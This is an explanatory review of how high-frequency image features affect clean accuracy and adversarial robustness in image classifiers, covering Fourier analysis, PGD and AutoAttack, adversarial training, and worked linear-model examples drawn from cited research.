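# High-frequency features, clean accuracy and adversarial robustness in image classifiers

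## Spatial frequency, adversarial attacks and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and returns a label such as "frog" or "truck". The best classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large sets of labelled photographs. Much of the research uses the datasets CIFAR-10, which has images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet, whose usual version has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. Someone with access to a network can often make it return a wrong label by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and they call a network robust if such changes rarely succeed.

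One explanation for classifiers' vulnerability to adversarial attacks is that networks can learn faint, rapidly varying patterns that help predict the label, and a small change to the image may be enough to overwrite them. Testing this requires a way to separate fine detail from coarse detail and a fixed rule for what an attacker may do.

### Images as sums of waves

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness changes across an image. Broad shapes and shading have low spatial frequency, while fine texture and sharp edges have high spatial frequency. Any digital image is exactly a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, and a Fourier transform calculates the strength of each wave.

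For example, a row of four pixels with brightnesses 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), can be split into two parts. The first is the average, 0.5, which is constant across the row and so has the lowest possible frequency. Subtracting it leaves +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1, an alternating part with the highest frequency that four pixels can hold. The squares of the four brightnesses add up to 1.04, of which the constant part contributes 1.00 and the alternating part 0.04. By Parseval's theorem, the total squared size of any image, or of any change to an image, is the same whether it is added up over pixels or over frequencies.

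The discrete Fourier transform does the same for a whole image, with waves running in every direction. Many studies use a close relative, the discrete cosine transform, which needs only cosines. For a row of d pixels x₀ to x₍d−1₎, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, write the strength of wave k, up to a scaling factor, as

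strength of wave k = Σⱼ xⱼ cos[(π/d)(j + ½)k], with j running from 0 to d − 1.

At k = 0 the cosine equals 1 everywhere, which gives the constant part. At larger values of k, the cosine oscillates more times across the row. For a two-dimensional image, the transform runs along the rows and then along the columns.

A low-pass filter keeps the slow waves and discards the rest, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) take the image's Fourier transform, set every frequency outside a chosen square to zero, and transform back. The square is centred on the lowest frequency for a low-pass filter and on the highest for a high-pass filter. For the four-pixel row, a low-pass filter returns the low-frequency component, which is 0.5 four times, and a high-pass filter returns the high-frequency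 component, which is the ±0.1 pattern. Experimenters choose the cutoff, so what counts as "high frequency" varies between studies.

In photographs of everyday scenes, the power of a wave, which is its squared strength, falls roughly as 1/f², where f is its frequency. A wave with sixteen times the frequency of another therefore has about 1/256 of its power and 1/16 of its strength. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) confirmed the law on 12,000 patches from the van Hateren photographs, a standard collection. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes an experiment in which the exponent barely changed even when Ruderman reduced every greyscale image in a collection to pure black and white.

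The exponent 2 is only a rule of thumb. Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, measured a steeper fall, close to 1/f³, on STL10, a set of small images of animals and vehicles. Single scenes differ much more than whole collections do. *Photoreceptor-specific scene statistics reveal melanopic structure in natural environments* reports that, for one of the eye's light-sensitive channels, the exponent for wave strength (not power) ranged from −0.20 in the flattest scene to −1.74 in the steepest. In both scenes, faster waves were individually fainter, but an image has room for many more fast waves than slow ones, and their combined power is not negligible.

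The usual limits on adversarial attacks cap how much pixel values can change, regardless of frequency. An attacker can therefore put the entire perturbation into frequencies where the photograph itself has almost no energy.

### Attacks and budgets

Write x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the change that the attacker adds. The loss L is a number that training tries to make small; it is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker's problem is then

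maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

with every pixel value staying between 0 and 1. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, count x + δ as an adversarial example if the network classifies x correctly and x + δ incorrectly. The limit ε is the perturbation budget.

The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Adding +0.03, −0.03, +0.03, −0.03 to the four-pixel row makes a change with an ℓ∞ size of 0.03 and an ℓ2 size of 0.06. This gap grows with the size of the image, so budgets in the two norms cannot be compared directly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so changing each by 0.031 gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.7.

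Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and papers quote budgets either in these grey levels or on a scale from 0 to 1, where one grey level is about 0.004. A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level, 4/255 is about 0.016, and 8/255 is about 0.031. Saving the picture as an ordinary file would round away a change of a quarter of a level, so attacks at that budget work only on the numbers fed directly into the network.

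RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, has made a few budgets standard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists them as ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. These budgets are very large for a network with ordinary training. One CIFAR-10 network of Ma and colleagues classified 90.2% of unaltered test images correctly (its clean accuracy). The share it classified correctly under attack (its robust accuracy) was 53.9% at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, 21.3% at 2/255 and 0.9% at 4/255. A figure for robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without its budget.

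Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the most common attack. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction of change that raises the loss. The attacker moves every value a small step in that direction, pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge, and repeats. For an ℓ∞ budget, the step as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it is

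xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L)),

where α is the step size and Π is the pull back into the budget. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. On that evidence they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

PGD can fail, which makes a weak network look robust. Croce and Hein traced failures to the fixed step size and the usual loss function. When a network is extremely confident, that loss goes flat and the computed gradient rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. For one published CIFAR-10 defence, dividing the network's raw scores by a constant made PGD far more effective without changing any predicted labels.

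Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is now the standard test. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, an attack called FAB that searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square Attack, which queries the network without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and 13 of them had robust accuracy more than ten points below the published figure. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test. It can miss an adversarial example that exists, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate of the true one. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, measured clean accuracy on the whole ImageNet test set but robust accuracy on 1,000 images, so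 their robust accuracy figures also have a sampling error of up to about three points either way.

Researchers can test which frequencies an attack exploits in two ways. In a filtered attack, they run PGD as usual, remove some frequencies from the finished perturbation and add the rest to the image. Shao and colleagues do this with the cosine transform. In a band-limited attack, they restrict the search to one frequency band from the start. A filtered attack can understate how vulnerable a classifier is to perturbations in a band, because PGD did not optimize the perturbation to work with that band alone.

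Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Standard training looks for network weights θ that make the loss small on ordinary images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst images within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

At each training step, the program attacks the current network with PGD and updates the weights on the attacked images instead of the originals. This takes a lot of computation because every update needs an attack of several steps, and it also changes the frequencies the network uses. In 2017, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. The most robust of the 98 models that Bunzel catalogues for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has 75.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% clean accuracy.

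### Three kinds of network

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier layers, so they cover larger areas of the image. The design therefore assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. ResNet is the best-known family of CNNs.

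A vision transformer (ViT) has far less of this built in. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels. A single linear layer, the patch embedding, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and position codes record where each patch came from. The network then alternates small per-patch layers with self-attention, which updates each patch with a weighted mixture of all the others, near or far. Apart from how the image is cut into patches, the network has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data.

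A hybrid vision transformer adds convolutions or similar local modules, usually before the attention blocks. Dosovitskiy and colleagues built one by feeding the transformer the output of a partial ResNet with 40 convolutional layers. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021) proposed replacing the patch embedding with a much lighter stem of five to seven convolutions, and removing one transformer block to keep the amount of computation the same. Other hybrids spread the convolutions through the network. *Compress image to patches for Vision Transformer* (2025) describes CvT as putting convolutional layers before each attention step.

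### Reliance and sensitivity

A network that "uses" high frequencies may rely on them, be sensitive to them, or both. Frequency reliance is how much removing a frequency band from the input reduces the network's accuracy. Frequency sensitivity is how much adding a small perturbation in that band changes the network's output.

Ma and colleagues show this with a linear model, and the four-pixel row gives a small version of it. Suppose that no training image has any alternating part and that the right answer depends only on the constant part. A model that gives the constant part a weight of 1 and the alternating part a weight of 0 makes no errors. A second model, with weights of 1 and 3, also makes none, because the alternating part is always zero. Filtering out the high frequencies changes neither model's answers, so neither relies on them. But adding a faint alternating pattern shifts the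 second model's output. Ma and colleagues show that, for error-free models of this kind, the expected loss under the worst ℓ2 change of size ε is ε²/2 times the sum of the squared weights. That is ε²/2 for the first model and ten times as much for the second. Both models fit the data perfectly, so ordinary training gives no reason to prefer the safer one.

When Ma and colleagues deleted more than half of the cosine waves from the training images, starting with the highest frequencies, accuracy on the original test images hardly fell. This shows that a network can learn the task without those waves, but not that a network trained on full images ignores them. They then divided the spectrum into ten bands and added noise of equal ℓ2 size to one band at a time. On CIFAR-100, networks trained with Adam or RMSProp, two optimisers that rescale the step for each weight, lost a lot of accuracy when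 the noise was in the middle and upper bands. Networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent lost very little when it was in the highest bands. Clean accuracy differed by less than 1.5 percentage points across the three optimisers, so a test on clean images would not have revealed this difference in sensitivity to noise.

Low frequencies are the opposite case, because networks rely on them but are not very sensitive to changes in the lowest ones. Yin and colleagues added single waves of fixed ℓ2 size to CIFAR-10 images and found that a network with standard training was highly sensitive at all but the lowest frequencies. Yet putting a high-pass filter, which removes low frequencies, in front of a network made it worse on clean images.

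Sensitivity also depends on the data. Using the same kind of single-wave noise, *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that a CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while a network for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs the same size as CIFAR-10's images, was sensitive only to low ones. Removing frequencies and adding noise sometimes give matching results. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested two models with both removal and equal-sized noise, and both sets of results matched the frequencies at which the models best detected faint patterns. A removal test alone cannot establish this agreement, so it needs to be checked for each network.

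## Why fine, faint patterns raise accuracy

Ordinary training makes a network use high-frequency patterns only to the extent that they help predict the labels. The best-known evidence that they do help comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They split each CIFAR-10 image into a low-frequency component, which contains the waves within a radius r of the lowest frequency, and a high-frequency component, which contains the rest. The radius is measured in cycles per image, so with r = 12 the low-frequency component contains waves that repeat up to twelve times across the 32 × 32 image.

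A ResNet-18 correctly labelled eight selected test images, including a truck, a cat, an airplane and a ship. When each image was split into frequency components at r = 12, the model also labelled the high-frequency component correctly but mislabelled the low-frequency one. To people, by contrast, the low-frequency component looks almost identical to the original, and the high-frequency component is barely visible.

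Eight hand-picked images show that this can happen, but not how often. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (Lin, Gao and Sang, 2022) gives a better indication. Its baseline CIFAR-10 network classified 43.2% of test images correctly from the high-frequency component alone at r = 10, and 27.2% at r = 12. At r = 16 accuracy was 10.5%, about what guessing would give (10%), so this network could not classify images from the very highest frequencies alone. The fine detail it could use was at somewhat lower frequencies.

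Wang and colleagues also checked whether the network was just responding to noise. They split the images by singular value decomposition, a common denoising method, and found far fewer images with the same odd behaviour. The frequency split was therefore better at isolating whatever the network was using.

### Training on one component

If high frequencies carry label information, a network should be able to learn from them alone. Wang and colleagues trained networks on only one component and tested them on ordinary, unfiltered images:

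| Cutoff r | Accuracy after low-frequency training | Accuracy after high-frequency training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

These networks all reached between 94% and 99% accuracy on their own training images. But the networks trained on high-frequency components did little better than guessing on ordinary test images, except at r = 4, where the "high" component still includes most of the middle frequencies.

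Yin and colleagues got an apparently contrary result when they trained and tested ImageNet networks on images with the same severe high-pass filtering. The networks reached more than 50% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. The images were so faint that a person could see nothing in them until the pixel values were rescaled. With severe low-pass filtering, which left only blobs of colour, accuracy was above 30%.

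Yin and colleagues showed that the band contains label information, while Wang and colleagues tested whether a rule learned from that band still works once the rest of the image is restored. The row of four pixels from the previous section shows how such a rule can fail. Suppose a linear model trains only on the alternating part, ±0.1, with the average removed. Because the average is always zero during training, the weight on it stays at its starting value. An ordinary row then has an average of 0.5, five times the size of the learned pattern, so even a small leftover weight can outweigh the pattern's effect on the output. The problem is much milder for a model trained on low frequencies, because photographs have so little energy in the high frequencies that ordinary test images add only faint detail to what it was trained on.

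This mismatch probably accounts for only part of the gap in the table. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) avoids the problem by training a ResNet-18 on STL10 images in which one band came from the labelled image and the other from a random different image. The training images therefore had energy at all frequencies, but only one band was informative. Either band was enough for high training accuracy, but the network that had to learn from high frequencies generalised poorly to the validation images. High-frequency patterns make a training set easy to memorise, but only some of what a network memorises from them holds for new images.

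### Low frequencies first

Wang and colleagues propose that a network first learns low frequencies and then gradually adds high ones, which raise its training accuracy further. They tested a ResNet-18 throughout training on low-pass copies of its training images. After one pass through the data, it already correctly classified about 40% of the copies made with the most severe filter (r = 4).

They repeated the run with randomly shuffled labels, so that the network could only memorise. The network needed 300 passes instead of 100 to reach a similar training accuracy, and it learned almost nothing that worked at r = 4. So its tendency to learn low frequencies first depends at least partly on the data. Broad shapes and colours predict the class across many images at once when the labels are true, but not when they are shuffled. Wang and colleagues conjecture that learning these features is therefore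 the quickest way to reduce the loss with true labels.

Lin and colleagues measured the order more directly. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image at each stage of training and recorded which frequencies dominated it. On CIFAR-10, the gradient's peak moved from low to high frequencies within about 20 passes and stayed high for the remaining 180 or so. Test accuracy rose fastest in the first 15 passes, so the long period dominated by high frequencies added only a small part of the final accuracy.

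They also altered the CIFAR-10 images to try to change the outcome. One version strengthened the high frequencies with the same set of filters for all ten classes. Another used separate filters for each class, so that the added detail indicated the label. At r = 12, accuracy on the high-frequency component was 27.2% for the baseline, 15.5% with the shared filters and 68.2% with the class-specific ones. Strengthening the fine detail made the network use it more only when the detail matched the label.

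The same order appears in transformers. *EfficientTrain* (2022), which uses this order to make training more efficient, tested it on DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer, trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures. To make the comparison fair, it used a low-pass and a high-pass filter that each left the finished network with 71.3% accuracy. Earlier in training, the network was more accurate on low-pass images. It scored 46.9% on them and 23.9% on high-pass images after 20 of the 300 passes through the training data, and 63.1% and 53.5% after 100 passes.

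### What the high frequencies are worth

The same transformer gives the clearest estimate of how much accuracy fine detail adds. With ordinary training, it reached 80.3%. When *EfficientTrain* trained it from start to finish on images that kept only the frequencies within a radius of 60, a little under a quarter of those in a 224 × 224 image, it reached 79.6%, a loss of 0.7 points. But when the network with ordinary training was tested on validation images put through this low-pass filter, accuracy fell to 71.3%, a loss of 9 points.

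The 9-point loss measures how much this particular network relies on the high frequencies. The 0.7-point loss is closer to what the band is worth for the task, because a network that never had the fine detail was nearly as accurate using other features. Ordinary training seems to make a network rely on fine patterns far more than the gain in accuracy justifies. That gain also comes late in training and quickly. A network trained on low-pass images for 225 passes and ordinary images for the last 75 reached 80.2%.

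Stricter filters reduce accuracy more. On CIFAR-10, the low-pass network of Yin and colleagues kept a square of 15 × 15 frequencies out of 32 × 32 and scored 92.4% on clean images, against 96.3% for the unfiltered network. The filter roughly doubled the error rate. On ImageNet, their network kept 45 × 45 out of 224 × 224, about 4% of the frequencies, and scored 70.8% against 76.2%.

How important high frequencies appear also depends on how the spectrum is divided. Most cutoffs put nearly all of a photograph's energy on one side. In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021) instead used bands of equal energy. For CIFAR-10 there were five, each with 20% of the energy, excluding the average brightness. They removed one band at a time from the test images, and for CIFAR-10 the third and fourth bands mattered most. The ranking changed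 with the dataset, but on every dataset, removing the middle and upper bands reduced accuracy the most relative to the distortion it caused. Abello and colleagues suggest calling this a "mid-frequency" bias rather than a "high-frequency" bias, which fits the finding of Lin and colleagues that the highest frequencies alone are useless.

Fine detail also matters in object detection, though it does not always help. Wang and colleagues split COCO photographs into low- and high-frequency components at a cutoff of 128 and tested an object detector on each. Its mean average precision, a combined score for finding and naming objects, was 35.6% on the original photographs, 27.5% on the low-frequency components and 10.7% on the high-frequency ones. In 1,684 of the 5,000 images, however, the detector recognised some objects better without the fine detail, and the researchers saw no obvious reason why.

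### Batch normalisation, mixup and other training choices

Several techniques became standard because they raised accuracy or sped up training, and some also make networks use high frequencies more. Wang and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network with each technique and plotted its accuracy on the low- and high-frequency components of the images as training went on.

Mixup trains a network on weighted averages of two images and their labels. It left test accuracy about the same but made the network much better at classifying high-frequency components, probably because nothing in the method favours low frequencies. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made little difference.

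Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network to a common average and spread, batch by batch. With it, the network learned more from both components, especially at r = 4 and r = 8. Wang and colleagues suggest that high-frequency signals start out much weaker than low-frequency ones, and that rescaling makes their strengths more equal. If so, batch normalisation should help less when there are no high frequencies to amplify. When they trained on low-frequency components alone, it no longer improved accuracy reliably, and it sped up training least at r = 4, where the images contained the fewest frequencies. These results support the explanation, but only for one type of network on small images.

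Wang and colleagues also report that larger batches made networks less responsive to high frequencies, and that among five optimisers, only plain stochastic gradient descent led networks to pick up high frequencies strongly. Ma and colleagues found that networks trained with that optimiser were the least disturbed by high-frequency noise. These findings seem to conflict, but Wang and colleagues measured how well a network classifies the high-frequency component, while Ma and colleagues measured its sensitivity to noise there. Differences in set-up may also contribute.

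### Recent classifiers

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that fine detail still matters to modern classifiers, but how much it adds depends heavily on the task. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed frequencies from both training and test images and trained a new network for each level of removal. On CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped noticeably only when few of the lower frequencies were left. Frequencies within the lower half of the spectrum contributed quite evenly, so the network was not relying on just the lowest few.

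Şirin and colleagues found that removing the lowest frequencies raised accuracy by up to 10% in tasks where texture decides the label, such as recognising tissue types, fabrics or ground surfaces. For ground surfaces, a ResNet-50 averaged 69.0% over six training configurations on full images and 76.8% without the four lowest frequency bands. Shading and background are easy to learn, and the researchers argue that once a network has learned them, the finer and more useful patterns get little of the training signal. Learning low frequencies first therefore lowers accuracy on these tasks. Removing the high frequencies lowered accuracy only slightly, but this doesn't show that they are uninformative, because the networks had hardly learned to use them.

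Removing the lowest frequencies affects large pretrained models differently. Şirin and colleagues tested this on the ground surfaces, training only a final linear layer on top of each model. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, improved by up to 1.5%. Its larger successor, DINOv3, held steady at first, and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, got sharply worse.

Fine detail also helps classifiers tell similar categories apart. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) describes a ResNet-18 on a fine-grained classification task with 518 × 518-pixel images. Light blurring removed little useful information, but heavy blurring made accuracy collapse, while high-pass filtering lowered it only gradually.

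Large models still use fine detail in ways that people do not. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) tested a wide range of networks, including OpenCLIP models (open versions of CLIP). Blurring the test images made almost all the networks rely more on shape than on texture. Moderate blurring also made their mistakes more like people's, but stronger blurring undid this gain. The effect was especially strong in OpenCLIP models that divide images into small, 14-pixel patches.

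Relying on such patterns may not make a network easier to attack. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched the whole spectrum for small sets of frequencies, about 5% of the total, that were enough for a network to recognise a class. Most of these sets corresponded to textures. A ResNet-18 recognised 66% of ordinary pictures of window screens, but 94% when the pictures were reduced to the chosen frequencies. Classes with such shortcuts had higher accuracy on ordinary test images and lower accuracy on cartoons, paintings and toys, where the texture is missing or different. They also had higher accuracy under attack at 4/255. The attack took only one gradient step, so it was much weaker than PGD and does not establish that those classes are robust. Still, a strong texture can be a reliable cue, and frequency alone does not determine how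 easily an attacker can overwrite a pattern.

### The claimed conflict between accuracy and robustness

Wang and colleagues go further and state the conflict as a formal result, their Corollary 1. Write x for an image, xₗ for its low-frequency component and d for any measure of distance. The corollary has two assumptions:

- A person gives x and xₗ the same label, because only the low frequencies are visible.
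- For at least one image, the network gives x and xₗ different labels.

There is therefore an image x on which the network cannot be both accurate and robust, as long as ε > d(x, xₗ). If the network classifies x correctly, it must misclassify the low-frequency component xₗ. Since xₗ lies within the budget ε, an attacker can use it as the adversarial example.

The reasoning is sound, but it proves very little. It shows that one adversarial image exists, provided the budget is large enough to reach xₗ, but not how many more there are. The proof also doesn't depend on frequency, since it would work for any change that flips the network's label but not a person's.

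For an image with a sharp edge it usually is not. Take a row of 32 pixels in which brightness jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 halfway along, a contrast of 0.5. The row consists of its average, 0.5, and eight waves with 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15 cycles. At the pixel next to the edge, each wave contributes exactly one eighth of the 0.25 by which that pixel differs from the average. A cutoff of r = 12 removes the waves with 13 and 15 cycles, so the pixel changes by

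0.25 × 2/8 = 0.0625, or about 16/255.

That is twice the standard budget of 8/255. At r = 8, the filter removes four waves and the change is about 32/255. Removing only the fastest wave makes a change of almost 8/255. If the edge runs from top to bottom of a grey CIFAR-10 image, filtering at r = 12 makes a change with an ℓ2 size of about 1.8, which also exceeds the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

At r = 12, an edge of this kind changes by no more than 8/255 if its contrast is below about 0.25, and a soft edge changes less than a sharp one. But the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change anywhere in the image, so one strong edge in a photograph is enough to put xₗ beyond the 8/255 limit. A gentler filter brings xₗ closer to the original image (at r = 16 this particular edge would not change at all), but it is also less likely to flip the network's answer, and the second assumption requires that flip.

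The standard CIFAR-10 network of Wang and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 85.6% but a robust accuracy of 0.3% under PGD with a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255. The attack succeeded on almost every image that the network had classified correctly, with a budget too small to blur a single sharp edge of moderate contrast. The corollary cannot explain a drop that large. PGD can add a faint pattern that the network treats as evidence of another class, so it does not have to erase the fine detail in a photograph.

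## Why faint patterns are cheap to attack

A small change to a faint pattern can flip a classifier's answer only if the classifier gives that pattern a large weight. Ordinary training can produce such weights in two ways. Some faint patterns are reliable evidence of the label, and weighting them heavily raises clean accuracy. Others hardly occur in the training images, so their weights can take almost any value without affecting the training loss. We can work out both cases exactly for a linear classifier.

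### The most accurate weights

Suppose that two equally common classes have the labels y = +1 and y = −1, and that a few independent features describe each image. Feature i equals yμᵢ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σᵢ, so its average is μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other. The classifier computes a score, Σ wᵢxᵢ, and predicts the label from its sign. The prediction is right when y times the score is positive. That product has mean Σ wᵢμᵢ and standard deviation √(Σ wᵢ²σᵢ²), so

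clean accuracy = Φ( Σ wᵢμᵢ / √(Σ wᵢ²σᵢ²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.

To find the best weights, write uᵢ = wᵢσᵢ. The fraction becomes Σ uᵢ(μᵢ/σᵢ) / ‖u‖, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is largest when uᵢ is proportional to μᵢ/σᵢ. The most accurate weights are therefore

wᵢ ∝ μᵢ / σᵢ²,

the mean divided by the variance. If a feature's mean and deviation both shrink tenfold, it is exactly as reliable as before, but its best weight grows tenfold. The classifier has to amplify a faint feature to make full use of it, and it amplifies anything an attacker adds to that feature by the same factor.

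An attacker who changes the features by δ changes the score by Σ wᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the most damaging δ points directly against the weights and lowers y times the score by ε‖w‖. This gives

robust accuracy = Φ( (Σ wᵢμᵢ − ε‖w‖) / √(Σ wᵢ²σᵢ²) ).

The features can be pixel values or wave strengths, since an ℓ2 budget is the same size for both. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes neither clean nor robust accuracy, so only the ratios between the weights matter.

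### A worked example

These numbers are invented for illustration. A low-frequency feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.6, and a high-frequency feature has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The high-frequency feature is ten times fainter but slightly more reliable, because its mean is 2 standard deviations from zero, compared with 1.67 for the low-frequency feature. The attack budget ε is 0.2.

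| Low-frequency weight | High-frequency weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95.2% | 90.9% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 96.0% | 91.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 96.6% | 91.3% |
| 1 | 5 | 98.9% | 77.0% |
| 1 | 14.4 | 99.5% | 31.7% |

The last row has the most accurate weights. The formula gives a weight of 1/0.36 ≈ 2.8 for the low-frequency feature and 0.1/0.0025 = 40 for the high-frequency one, a ratio of 14.4. Nearly all of the attack is therefore spent on changing the high-frequency feature. That feature moves by almost 0.2, twice its mean, so an average value of +0.1 becomes −0.1 and counts as equally strong evidence for the wrong class. The low-frequency feature moves by only 0.014.

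Using the faint feature slightly improves both figures. With the low-frequency weight fixed at 1 and a high-frequency weight of w, the feature adds 0.1w to the average score, while the attack subtracts 0.2√(1 + w²) instead of 0.2. For small w, the extra damage is about 0.1w², less than the 0.1w gain. Robust accuracy peaks at a weight of about 0.55, and above about 1.3 the classifier would be more robust without the feature.

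This small gain depends on the ℓ2 norm, which makes the attacker split one perturbation budget between the features. If the attacker could change each feature by 0.2 independently, the damage would be 0.2 times the sum of the absolute weights. At a high-frequency weight of 1, robust accuracy would be 87.8%, below the 90.9% for the low-frequency feature alone.

### Amplitude relative to the budget

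A feature is easy to attack when its amplitude is small compared with the budget. Its frequency doesn't appear in these formulas. Suppose the high-frequency feature had mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, making it ten times larger but no more reliable. The most accurate classifier would still have 99.5% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy would rise from 31.7% to 98.7%. If the feature stayed faint and the budget fell to 0.02 instead, robust accuracy would be 98.9%.

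Frequency matters because it is linked to amplitude. In photographs, power falls roughly as 1/f², so high-frequency patterns tend to be fainter and easier to overwrite. But a strong high-frequency texture can be harder to overwrite than a very slight low-frequency difference in shading. Real attacks also use low frequencies.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, measured this on real images. For a linear feature with weights a, scaled to unit variance, he split its worst-case correlation with the label into two terms:

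correlation under attack = correlation on clean images − ε · ‖a‖ / (typical size of the feature before scaling).

This form applies to an ℓ2 attack, and "typical size" means the root mean square. In the worked example, the attack lowers the low-frequency feature's correlation from 0.86 to 0.69 and the high-frequency feature's from 0.89 to −0.89.

Goh then took CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs and split them into their singular vectors, the independent directions along which the images vary. A feature's robustness along each direction is its amplitude. As expected, the high-frequency directions were less robust than the low-frequency ones, but they were also less useful. The high-frequency feature in the worked example is both fragile and highly predictive, but no single direction in the truck and frog images was.

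Such a feature can still arise when a classifier adds up many weak ones. Take 100 independent features, each with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.05. One alone gives 57.9% accuracy. Their sum divided by 10 has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05, like the high-frequency feature above, and gives 97.7%. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can flip the sign of the combined feature's mean by moving each of the 100 features by 0.02. Goh built a useful but fragile feature from the CIFAR-10 data by adding up all the directions below a chosen level of robustness.

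For a small enough change to the image, a deep network's loss is approximately linear, with the gradient acting as the weights. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) proved that the Fourier transform of this gradient is the gradient with respect to the wave strengths. One calculation per image therefore shows how strongly the loss responds to each frequency. The paper averaged these responses over 1,000 test images and found that the pattern was consistent from image to image but depended on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. Unlike the weights of a linear model, the gradient changes as the image changes, so this method describes small perturbations better than large ones.

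### Non-robust features

The idea that adversarial attacks exploit real evidence comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker lowers y·f(x) as far as the budget allows. A useful, non-robust feature, such as the high-frequency feature in the worked example, is useful but not robustly useful.

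To test whether real networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues deliberately mislabelled images. For each CIFAR-10 image, they chose another class as the target, added a small perturbation that made a standard network predict that class, and gave the image the target's label. A picture of a dog with a barely visible perturbation might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on a dataset of these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

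With random targets, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. In a harder version, every class had a fixed target, so all dogs might be labeled "cat". The visible content of the training images then pointed consistently to the wrong class. The network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% for random targets and 64.4% for fixed ones.

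The version with fixed targets is better evidence. Goh (2019, *Robust Feature Leakage*) pointed out that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier on only ten robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary test images after training on the random-target data, so part of the random-target result came from robust features. After training on the fixed-target data, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing.

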